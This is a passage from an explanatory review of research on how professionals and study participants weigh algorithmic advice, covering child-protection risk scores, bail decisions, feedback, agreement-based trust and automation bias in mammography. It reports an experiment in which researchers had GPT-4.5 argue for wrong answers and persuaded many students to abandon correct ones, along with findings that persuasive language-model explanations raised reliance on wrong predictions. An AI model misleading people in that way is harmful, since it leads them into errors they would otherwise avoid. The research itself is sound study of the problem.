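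The results on false alarms were less reassuring. Workers appeared more likely to investigate a report with a mistaken flag than a similar report without one, and those investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. Only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, so neither result is certain. The two papers are compatible, because workers could have rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still followed too many of them. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a flag, which made rejecting one more trouble than accepting it.

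The workers had some advantages that other professionals may lack. Most errors were small, and only about 10 per cent of scores were off by more than five points. Many workers had also learned to read family records before the tool existed. If the county had hidden the records, or hired people who had only worked with scores, the fault might have done more damage.

### Fairness and small numbers

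Supporters of discretion also argue that professionals can make decisions fairer. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that using Allegheny's tool alone to select the same number of families would have led to investigations of 66 per cent of reports involving Black children and 51 per cent of other reports. Workers using the tool investigated 62 and 53 per cent respectively. This gap of nine percentage points was the same before the tool was introduced, so workers prevented it from growing but did not reduce it. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than teams chose without it. These estimates are firmer than those about harm because they do not depend on assumptions about how much an investigation helps. However, a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer if the groups face different risks.

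The Colorado trial also found signs that seeing the score made the teams' decisions fairer. Among children with below-median scores, teams that could not see the score were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. When teams could see the score, this gap almost disappeared. But only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, and the finding depends on dividing the scores at the median. In the analysis planned before the trial, which used the full range of scores, the reduction was about half as large and not statistically significant.

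The results for children's health are no firmer. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income all narrowed by more than half, but each change could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported that the four changes together were highly significant, but the researchers later traced this result to an error in how a statistics program handled the data. The trial provides better evidence that the score helped children overall than that it helped disadvantaged children most.

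### One expert or five

Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied made poor decisions when they overrode the model, even though they had information it didn't use, so having more facts than the model is not enough to override it well. But the judges decided alone, while the Colorado teams discussed each case for 20 minutes on average.

Team discussion may therefore explain some of what looks like individual expertise. One worker might remember the family, another might notice that the allegation was new, and a third might object that the score reflected only old reports. Discussion alone cannot explain the fall in injuries, because the teams that could not see the score held the same meetings. But the score might have helped only because several people were there to question it.

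Grimon and Mills compared teams of different sizes to look for signs of this. Harm appeared to fall somewhat more with larger teams, but the difference was too uncertain to count as evidence, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random. To separate the value of expertise from that of discussion, researchers would need to give the same score to some workers deciding alone and others deciding together.

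## The view that missing feedback explains the poor results

The Colorado teams made better decisions when they could see a score, even though they seldom learned what became of the families they left alone. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found that a model usually improved people's decisions in experiments also, but that people with a model did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Supporters of the fourth view blame the experiments, most of which never told participants when they or the model had been wrong.

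### Gains and losses behind the average

The meta-analysis expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much the scores typically vary:

g = (average score of people with the model − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Dividing the difference in scores by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare results measured in different ways, such as diagnoses marked right or wrong and house prices predicted in dollars. The resulting figure, g, includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. The overall g was −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people with the model would score 2.3 points less than the people or the model alone, whichever did better. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.39 to −0.07, so the loss is probably real but could be very small.

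This average covers two opposite patterns. People and models together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the model alone when the model was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust a model. People also made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of these systems. If they keep most of their first answers however good the model is, they lose a great deal of accuracy when the model is better than they are, but little otherwise.

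The loss was also concentrated in choices between fixed options (−0.27). Tasks such as writing showed a gain (0.19), but it could be due to chance. Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

### Ten papers that gave feedback

For each of the 74 papers behind these results, Berger and colleagues recorded whether participants had any chance to learn. In the typical study, people came for one session, had no practice, answered about 30 questions and never saw the right answers. The ten papers that provided outcome feedback supplied 98 of the 370 results. The August 2026 version of the analysis compares results with and without feedback, first in all the studies and then only in those where the model's answers came with explanations.

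| | g without feedback | g with feedback | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The brackets give the range that contains the true value with 95 per cent probability, under the researchers' assumptions. The differences don't match the other columns exactly because each figure is the midpoint of its own set of estimates. In studies without explanations, feedback appeared to make no difference.

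Berger and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check them against results. Suppose a model marks the part of an X-ray that led it to report a fracture. A doctor who later learns the right answers may discover that the model often mistakes old, healed breaks for new ones. Without that feedback, the doctor has only the mark, which may make a wrong report look better supported.

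The evidence for this view is suggestive at best. Across all the studies, the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback makes a difference as if it makes none. The ratio is 21 for studies with explanations, which is much stronger evidence, but the estimate for explanations combined with feedback rests on 24 results from only four papers.

None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the ten that provided it may have had better results for another reason, such as tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one of the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined, and feedback was always associated with better results. This makes those features less likely explanations, but Berger and colleagues could not adjust for unrecorded differences. They say that only experiments that vary feedback can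 establish its effect.

The comparison might also understate the benefit. Most papers reported one average for the whole session, which includes the mistakes people made before they had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found three data sets that recorded every answer in order. In these, participants moved towards a more accurate model over time only when the task gave them informative signals.

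### Questions that participants could not have answered

Someone who follows a model's wrong advice may have judged badly, or may have had no way of knowing better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments cannot distinguish the two. They say researchers can call a departure from the best response biased only if a perfectly rational person, given the same information as the participants, could have worked out that response.

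A rational person would need to know the possible answers, how the researchers will score them, and how likely each outcome is given what is on the screen. An earlier version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), describes an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. A model predicts whether each flight will be late, and participants know that it is right 80 per cent of the time. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. The researchers do not tell them how often flights are late or whether their decisions were correct. Participants also see a confidence figure, but its description is too vague for them to work out how likely a flight is to be late.

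Suppose the model is right about 80 per cent of late flights and 80 per cent of punctual ones, leaving aside the confidence figure.

| Out of 1,000 flights | If half are late | If one in ten is late |
|---|---|---|
| Late, and the model predicts a delay | 400 | 80 |
| Punctual, but the model predicts a delay | 100 | 180 |
| Chance of a delay when the model predicts one | 80% | 31% |

When the model predicts a delay, people should turn down the flight if half of all flights are late, but book it anyway if only one in ten is. Participants who don't know how common delays are cannot know whether to follow the model, so researchers who accused them of over-reliance would be blaming them for not using information they never had. Feedback would gradually show participants how common delays are, but they would learn very little from each flight, so the study would need a lot of questions.

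Hullman and colleagues found 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to identify flaws in people's judgement. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and 7 did so in every version. Another 4 papers described their methods too vaguely to tell.

This criticism weakens some of the laboratory evidence that people follow or override models too readily, but it does not change the scores. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show whether a model made decisions more accurate, even if it cannot show that people used the model badly. In the hotel-review experiment, people using the model scored four points lower than the model alone, and that loss is real whether they were biased or just poorly informed. The loss matters when deciding whether to adopt the model, though reducing it requires knowing the cause.

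### More trust, but little more accuracy

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) describes two later experiments that varied feedback directly. In them, 1,511 people estimated how likely pairs of speed daters were to want a second date. Participants judged 12 couples alone, the first two for practice, and then judged them again with the help of a model that was right about 79 per cent of the time. Some participants learned what the couple had decided after each revised answer.

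Ahn and colleagues measured trust by the weight people gave to the model's estimate, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Feedback raised this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It had a smaller effect on accuracy, reducing people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the change could easily be due to chance.

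One reason is that feedback made people's reactions more extreme. If someone first answers 40 per cent, sees the model's prediction of 60 and changes their answer to 70, they have overshot the model, with a weight of 1.5. If they change it to 30, they have moved away from the model, with a weight of −0.5. Feedback increased the share of overshooting answers from 8 to 21 per cent and the share that moved away from 3 to 7 per cent. It produced more very accurate answers but also more very inaccurate ones. When following the model had just made an answer worse, people also gave the model less weight in their next couple of answers, although one bad prediction is weak evidence against a model that is usually right.

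Feedback can even lead people away from good advice. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1986 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, in which people judged from three grades on a report card whether a student had won honours. They had a simple rule that was right 70 per cent of the time, and the researchers warned some of them that people who tried to beat it did much worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored less than 70 per cent. They departed from it more when they received feedback.

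Someone who always follows the rule gets 70 per cent of cards right, while someone who follows it on a random 70 per cent of cards and gives the opposite answer on the rest gets 58 per cent right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Each time feedback reveals that the rule was wrong, people are tempted to look for a pattern that would have predicted the error. If no such pattern exists, acting on a guessed one makes their results worse.

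### Telling a good adviser from a bad one

Feedback has a much larger effect when people have to discover that an adviser is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with language models. In one, psychology students first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. About 200 then discussed five of their answers with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations with some students, and for the wrong answer every time with others. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the right answer after each conversation.

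In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against a correct answer the student had given. The students' average confidence in these answers had been 95 per cent. The table shows the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students without feedback did not become warier of a model that had misled them four times in a row. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. Students with feedback were far harder to persuade if the model had been wrong before. Two earlier experiments had the same pattern, although their final question was one the student had been unsure about. In those experiments, the model persuaded about nine in ten students without feedback, whether or not it had been wrong before.

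The results in the left-hand column are less encouraging. Among students whose adviser had always been right, those with feedback were more likely to abandon a correct answer than those without. They had correctly learned that the adviser was reliable, and then followed it when it made its first mistake. Because the adviser was always wrong in the fifth conversation for these students, the experiment cannot show whether feedback would make people more accurate with a good model that errs occasionally. It suggests that feedback about a model's general record won't protect people from its rare errors.

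To benefit from a model's output, people need to know which cases it is likely to get wrong. Liang and colleagues gave participants tasks such as judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants were right about 95 per cent of the time on easy displays and 52 per cent on hard ones, while the algorithm was right 70 per cent of the time on both. With equal numbers of easy and hard displays, a person would average about 74 per cent working alone and 70 per cent always following the algorithm. Using the algorithm only for the hard displays would raise the average to about 83 per cent.

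Participants knew the algorithm's accuracy, and they tended to ignore the algorithm on easy displays and rely on it for hard ones. When the researchers added training and performance summaries, people relied on the algorithm more, but also experimented with it and checked its recommendations. This is good evidence that people can learn when to use a model. But the task made that decision unusually simple, because anyone could see whether a display was easy or hard. A bail judge has no comparable sign that the software has misjudged a particular defendant.

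### Do explanations need feedback?

If Berger and colleagues are right, adding explanations should have helped the speed-dating participants who also received feedback. Ahn and colleagues tested this by showing some participants a chart of the factors that mattered most to the model, in general or for that specific couple. The charts had no reliable effect on trust and no detectable effect on accuracy, with or without feedback.

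Ahn and colleagues' study is the better evidence about cause and effect because it assigned both feedback and explanations at random. But it used a single prediction task with one style of chart, and ten couples give people few chances to learn when an explanation is misleading. Berger and colleagues' comparison covers more kinds of task, but other differences between the studies could explain the result. The claim that explanations need feedback remains plausible but unconfirmed until someone randomises both over a longer series of decisions.

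Separate evidence suggests that explanations can do harm. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people followed a model's predictions more often when a language model explained them. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed. The effect may also depend on the user. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025) found that high-ability participants performed best with a model that gave no explanation. These participants had less to learn from the model and were more inclined to dismiss good advice.

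### When the answers do not come

Some researchers leave out feedback deliberately. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made eight decisions with an AI and never learned whether they were right. This was meant to imitate professional work where results come late or not at all. Such an experiment may underestimate what people and models could achieve together, but still be a more realistic guide to bail hearings or child protection than one with feedback. If so, the fourth view would explain why these professionals get less from a model than they could, but offer them no obvious remedy.

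Even professionals who received every result promptly would need many cases to learn that the model was the better judge. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the professional and the model disagree on 25, and the model is right on 15 of those. At that rate, they would disagree about seven times in a typical experiment of 30 questions. There is a 29 per cent chance that the professional would be right in most of those disagreements and conclude that the model was the weaker judge. The chance of being misled in this way is still about 15 per cent after 100 questions and falls below 2 per cent after 400.

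A worker who learned the results of only 30 per cent of cases would have to make more than 1,300 decisions to see 400 results. If the results came only from families the agency had investigated, they might also be a poor guide to the families it had not investigated. Even then, the results would show only that the model was better overall. A worker who therefore always followed the model would only match it. To do better than the model, they would have to learn in which kinds of case their own judgement was better, and each kind would supply only a fraction of the results.

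Late results create another difficulty, because by then the professional has usually received a lot of other advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this problem with a game in which several AI advisers make recommendations at each step. A player who ends with a low score has to work out which adviser was at fault, and when. A social worker who hears two years later that a child has gone into foster care has a harder version of this problem, because the model's score, the supervisor and the family's circumstances may all have contributed.

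The Colorado teams benefited from a model without getting such feedback, and an employer may be able to supply some of the missing information directly. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to predict whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some of these participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its overall accuracy, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. Everyone received feedback after each answer, but information about the model's performance still improved participants' accuracy. Seeing the model's confidence or its accuracy for similar people also helped them tell when to trust it.

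An agency could give its staff figures like these even if they never learned the results of their own decisions. It would have to calculate the figures from past cases with known outcomes, so in child protection they would probably show how well the model predicts foster placement, not harm. Professionals would also need figures on their own accuracy to compare with the model's. A hospital could help its radiologists estimate theirs by having them practise on old scans with known biopsy results. But doctors order biopsies mainly for patients who already look ill, so the practice cases would include few cancers that nobody suspected.

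## How people judge a model when they cannot see its results

A professional who has neither results nor figures on a model's accuracy still has to decide how far to trust it. Experiments suggest that many people compare the model's answers with their own and trust it more when the two match. As a result, the same person can rely too much on one model and too little on another. By contrast, people who believed whatever the software displayed would follow it too readily, and people who believed only themselves would override it too readily.

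### Agreement in place of results

Lu and Yin tested how people judge a model when they cannot see its results. In three experiments, online workers predicted whether one speed dater wanted to see the other again, once before seeing the model's answer and once after.

In the first experiment, 301 people judged 20 dates and then 10 more, without learning whether they or the model had been right. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20, and at least 80 per cent of them had given the same answer on each. This majority answer was right for 14 of the 20. The researchers set the model's answers by hand so that they matched the majority's on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these dates, depending on the group. In all three groups, the model was right on 14 of the 20.

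To keep the accuracy equal, Lu and Yin made the model contradict a wrong majority answer whenever they made it contradict a right one. The model that always matched the majority therefore repeated all of the majority's six mistakes. The model that matched it 40 per cent of the time corrected all six but made six different ones, so it offered much more to anyone who could tell its good advice from its bad.

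The 40 per cent group relied on the model less than the 100 per cent group did. Every group saw the same model answers for the last ten dates, which people in the pilot had felt unsure about. On those dates, the 100 per cent group's final answers matched the model's more often than the 40 per cent group's did, by 0.34 standard deviations. When their first answer differed from the model's, the 100 per cent group also switched to the model's answer more often, by 0.49 standard deviations. They relied on the model more whether it was right or wrong. They had also come to think their model more accurate, competent and reliable than the 40 per cent group thought theirs.

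### When agreement is a sound guide

Judging a model by agreement is not foolish. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability h and a model does so with probability m. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

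If a person is right 80 per cent of the time, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with them in 74 per cent of cases, and a model that is right 60 per cent of the time will agree in 56 per cent. The person can therefore find the better model by counting how often each one agrees with them. The count does not directly measure a model's accuracy, because even a perfect model would agree with this person only 80 per cent of the time. Someone who treats every disagreement as the model's mistake will underrate any model that does better than chance.

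Agreement is more informative on questions the person usually gets right. Suppose the 80 per cent is an average over two sets of cases of equal size. In the first set, the person feels sure and is right 95 per cent of the time. In the second, they feel unsure and are right 65 per cent of the time.

| Cases | Agreement with a 90% accurate model | Agreement with a 60% accurate model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
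| Person sure (95% right) | 86% | 59% | 27 points |
| All cases (80% right) | 74% | 56% | 18 points |
| Person unsure (65% right) | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Person guessing (50% right) | 50% | 50% | None |

A person who is only guessing will agree with any model half the time. A recruiter with no skill, for example, could not use agreement to tell a good hiring model from a useless one, however many applicants the recruiter and the model both assessed. It therefore makes sense for people to judge a model mainly by the cases they feel sure about, provided they really are right more often when sure.

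The formula also fails when the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes. A model that copied all of a person's answers would always agree with them and add nothing. A smaller overlap in errors can mislead too. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, the professional was right on 75, the model was right on 80, and they agreed on 75. With independent errors, they would have agreed on only 65. A professional who knew their own accuracy and used the formula to work backwards from 75 agreements would conclude that the model was always right.

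Professionals and the models they use are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A radiologist and a model may both misread the same shadow. A model that predicts foster placement learns from the past decisions of caseworkers and courts, so it may repeat their oversights. Today's caseworkers may then take its agreement with their own judgement as independent support.

### Advisers who share a person's mistakes

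In Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, one group of volunteers worked with advisers whose errors were independent of theirs, and a later group worked with advisers whose errors were not. The volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, judged which had more dots, and said how sure they were. They then heard recorded advice from one of four virtual advisers and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that first answers were right about 71 per cent of the time. Half the volunteers heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, while the others saw only a summary of their accuracy after each block of questions.

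In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. The more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers, even among those who got no feedback on individual answers. Feedback made no reliable difference, as the formula predicts.

In the second experiment, with another 46 people, the researchers made some advisers share the participant's mistakes and others correct them. The table shows two of the four advisers and assumes that the participant gets seven out of ten first answers right.

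| | Adviser who shares mistakes | Adviser who corrects mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the participant's 7 right answers | 5.5 times | 5.5 times |
| Agrees with the participant's 3 wrong answers | 2.5 times | 0.5 times |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 60% |
| Adviser's accuracy | 60% | 80% |

People without feedback said they had more trust in advisers who agreed with them, and their ratings showed no sign that they had noticed which advisers were accurate. People with feedback rated accurate advisers higher, but they also rated advisers somewhat higher for agreeing with them.

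Even without feedback, people changed their answers somewhat more for accurate advisers, although agreement had a larger effect. Pescetelli and Yeung attribute this influence of accuracy to people's tendency to feel less sure when they are wrong. An adviser who disagrees mainly with their mistakes will mostly contradict them when they already have doubts, so they may hold the disagreement against the adviser less. This requires people to sense when they are likely to be wrong. They may be able to do so in the dot task, but Kahneman and Klein would not expect it in work that gives people little chance to learn valid cues.

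### Certainty, and a known accuracy rate

In their third experiment, Lu and Yin tested whether it matters how sure people are when they agree or disagree with a model. The 402 participants judged 12 dates and then 10 more, again without learning any results. The model was right about 10 of the first 12 dates and matched the majority on eight. The researchers varied whether six of those eight were dates people would feel sure about, and did the same for the four on which the model contradicted the majority.

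When people had felt sure about the dates on which they agreed with the model, they relied on it less if they also felt sure about the dates on which they disagreed. Their rate of matching the model was 0.28 standard deviations lower, and their rate of switching to its answer was 0.27 standard deviations lower. When they had felt unsure about the dates on which they agreed, their confidence in the disagreements made no clear difference. Lu and Yin worry that people who think they lack expertise may not be alarmed when a model contradicts something they do know.

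This result is less certain than the first experiment's. The four groups agreed with the model at different rates, so Lu and Yin excluded the 94 people who had agreed with it on more than eight of the first 12 dates. But the dates each group saw had affected how often people agreed, so these exclusions may have left groups that differed in other ways.

In the second experiment, 466 participants judged the same 30 dates as those in the first, with a model that matched the majority on either 50 or 80 per cent of the first 20. This time, they then learned that the model had been right about either 50 or 80 per cent of those 20. Those told 80 per cent matched the model more often on the last ten dates, by 0.39 standard deviations, and switched to its answer more often, by 0.32. How often the model had agreed with them no longer had a clear effect.

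Among people who saw the 80 per cent figure, those whose model had often disagreed with them even seemed to follow it slightly more, though this could be due to chance. Following it more would have been reasonable, because anyone who agrees with a model on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and learns that it was right on 80 per cent of them, cannot have been right on more than 70 per cent. Participants could therefore also learn something about their own accuracy from the figure.

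These results support the fourth view, because people stopped relying on agreement once they had better evidence. They also give reason for caution about accuracy figures. Participants learned how the model had done on 20 dates that people tend to feel sure about, and applied this to 10 that people tend to feel unsure about, on which the model might have done much worse. A professional can make the same mistake with a figure that comes from easier cases or from a different kind of client.

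### Agreement can raise confidence in oneself

Another experiment found much less effect on reliance. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, had 493 online workers predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again within three years. In the first 15 cases, the model matched the participant's initial answer on one, five or nine of the ten hardest. The researchers arranged this by switching between two real models that had equal overall accuracy but gave opposite answers on those cases. Only some participants learned what had happened to each defendant.

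In the next 15 cases, people whose model had agreed with them more often did not clearly rely on it more. The main exception was among people who got no feedback. Those whose model had agreed with them five times switched to its answer somewhat more often than those whose model had agreed once. Those whose model had agreed nine times did not switch more often than the group with five.

Agreement made people more confident in their own predictions when they had received no feedback, but had no detectable effect on confidence among people who had seen the outcomes. Among those without feedback, people rated their ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale after five matches than after one. Ratings were a further 0.17 points higher after nine matches, though this difference could be due to chance.

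The agreement formula may explain why Fogliato and colleagues found so little effect on reliance. Their participants, who predicted arrests, were right only 45 per cent of the time on the hard cases, so the model's agreement on those cases was almost no evidence of its quality. Lu and Yin's participants, by contrast, judged dates that they felt sure about and mostly got right. Fogliato's participants may therefore have been sensible not to trust the model more after it agreed with them. They had no better reason to trust themselves more, since the other model, which was just as accurate overall, would have disagreed with them.

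The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on reliance, because its participants were spread over 18 groups and another 369 people had failed the attention checks. But if the effect on confidence also occurs at work, it could matter even to professionals whose use of a model never changes. A screener who grows more confident because the model's scores keep matching their own may be less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, or more likely to override the model when it disagrees.

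### Professionals and advice that matches their first view

The people in these experiments had no special training, but the pathology experts who estimated tumour cells also seemed to favour advice close to their own opinion. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the experts' estimates, examined cases where an expert was wrong by more than five percentage points both before and after seeing the model's figure.

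In some of these cases, the model's figure was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In their final answers, the experts then gave the model's figure a weight of 0.60 and their own first estimate a weight of 0.25. When the model's figure was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the model's figure was close, with an average rating of 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24, although their answers were wrong in both sets of cases.

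Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, but the difference in weights probably exaggerates it. When two figures are close together, it is hard to tell which one a final answer follows. A simpler measure shows a smaller difference: experts moved about 55 per cent of the way to a nearby figure and 49 per cent of the way to a distant one. The researchers also selected the nearby cases, but not the distant ones, partly by the direction of the expert's final error. And experts can have good reason to give less weight to a figure far from their own, because a large gap may mean the model has misread the image. The extra confidence is the clearer danger, since an expert who feels sure of a wrong estimate is unlikely to count the cells again.

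Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen the bias, but the pressure seemed to weaken it slightly. When experts had ten seconds per image, it mattered less whether the model's figure was close to their own. The researchers suggest that rushed experts may accept advice without comparing it much with their own view.

They also describe similar findings from other professions. Psychologists were more willing to accept an AI's triage recommendations when these matched their own judgement. Healthcare professionals deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 used a model's explanations to justify their first decision, but kept it even when the explanations contradicted it. In a study of recurring ear infections, physicians almost never revised a wrong judgement that the AI had confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

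The ear infection result does not require much bias, because a physician has no obvious reason to change an opinion that a second source has just supported. In the example of a hundred cases, the professional and the model made the same error in ten. Better judgement about disagreements would not prevent those ten errors. They are also the hardest for a supervisor to find, because there is no override to draw attention to them.

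### How seeing the answer first creates agreement

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the professional sees the advice before forming an opinion. In *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked students to estimate the years of 100 historical events, such as the completion of the Empire State Building. Some students gave their own estimate before seeing another student's, while others saw the other student's estimate first. Both groups then judged how likely the true year was to fall within a given range around the other student's estimate.

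By that point, both groups had the same information. In the first experiment, those who had seen the other estimate before making their own gave it a 53 per cent chance of being roughly right, compared with 48 per cent for those who had seen it afterwards. The true figure was 18.5 per cent.

In a later experiment with 88 students, the researchers asked those who saw the other student's estimate first to write down what they would have guessed without it. Their answers were typically 22 years from that estimate, compared with 57 years for students who hadn't seen it. Those who saw the estimate first could not work out what they would have thought on their own, and they took the closeness of the two answers as a sign that the other student was right. Once the researchers adjusted for this closeness, the difference in confidence between the two groups disappeared.

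The effect on confidence was only about five percentage points, and the advisers were other students. But the same process could affect a bail judge who reads the risk score along with the rest of the file. If the score shapes the judge's first impression, the judge may later remember that impression as an independent view that the score confirmed. Over hundreds of cases, this would produce a record of agreement that was largely due to the score. Asking people to notice the influence may not help. In another of Koehler and Beauregard's experiments, students who rated how much the other person's estimate had affected their own were no less confident in that person's estimate.

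### Confident and fluent advice

People also take an adviser's tone as evidence. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, every adviser said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the rest. Two of the four were always right when they said "I'm sure", while the wording of the other two was unrelated to their accuracy. Confident advice had more influence, with or without feedback.

People who received feedback gave extra weight to "I'm sure" mainly when it came from an adviser whose confidence was informative. People without feedback showed a weaker form of this tendency, and it could have been due to chance. They were still influenced more overall by the advisers whose confidence was informative, so they had learned something from comparing the advice with their own judgement. The experiment had only 23 people in each group, too few to determine how much less people learned without feedback.

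Pescetelli and Yeung also cite earlier work by Sunita Sah and colleagues, in which people who got no feedback were influenced more by confident advisers, whether or not those advisers were accurate. When people could easily check the advisers' accuracy, confident advisers who turned out to be wrong lost credibility. A professional who never learns the results cannot penalise misplaced confidence in this way.

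There is much less evidence about fluent wording, and the review of AI and clinical reasoning found no direct test of its effect. The closest is the experiment in which GPT-4.5 persuaded many students to abandon correct answers they had felt sure about. If those students had judged the model only by whether it agreed with those answers, they would have dismissed it. Something in its arguments persuaded them despite the disagreement, but the experiment did not separate the arguments' style from their content.

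Doctors and nurses can sometimes sense that well-written advice is wrong and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject recommendations about 21 fictional patients. ChatGPT had drafted both the correct and the deliberately wrong recommendations, so style probably gave little clue to which was which. Before learning the answer, participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them.

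These participants learned whether each recommendation was correct before moving to the next patient, so missing feedback cannot explain why they accepted so many. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask what participants would have decided alone. Most were nurses, and diagnosis is usually a physician's job, so some may have lacked the knowledge to reject a plausible diagnosis. Even so, their trust and behaviour differed, so a survey in which staff report little trust in bad advice would not prove that they reject it.

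### Blaming the wrong adviser

When results do arrive, people have to decide whose advice to blame. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* analyses how 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. In each of six games, players divided five aircraft between the two tasks every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw their final score.

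The timing of the defence affected the score more than the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy appeared. A player who did badly after following both advisers therefore had more reason to question the defence adviser.

After a poor score, players who had attacked early often waited longer to attack in the next game but kept the same approach to defence. They did this much less often after a good score. Heavy losses also tended to make players more cautious, although the most successful approach was fairly bold. The researchers conclude that players blamed the attack adviser for a problem that came mainly from the defence.

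The researchers inferred blame from changes in strategy, so players may not have been blaming anyone. Both tasks used the same five aircraft, and a player who recognised that the defence had failed might have delayed the attack to keep some in reserve. The experiment also cannot show that delay caused the error, because no comparison group learned the effect of each decision immediately. Players could watch the battle as it unfolded, so they had more information than a social worker who hears bad news months later. Someone who picks the wrong cause may start to distrust a correct score or keep trusting a wrong one.

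## Whether seniority protects against wrong advice

In most experiments that compare senior and junior staff, the senior staff give more right answers when the model is wrong. This may be because people who judge a model by comparing it with their own opinion are harder to mislead when that opinion is good. If so, a hospital could count on its senior doctors to catch errors that a trainee would accept. But senior staff would usually have given more right answers without the model as well, so they may know more without being any better at resisting bad advice.

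### Wrong advice about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

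Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the 11 inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, the 11 moderately experienced readers for 13 months, and the five very experienced readers for almost 11 years. The table shows how often each group chose the right category.

| Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
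|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. Dratsch had expected wrong advice to affect juniors most, but said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that its effect on highly experienced radiologists was surprising.

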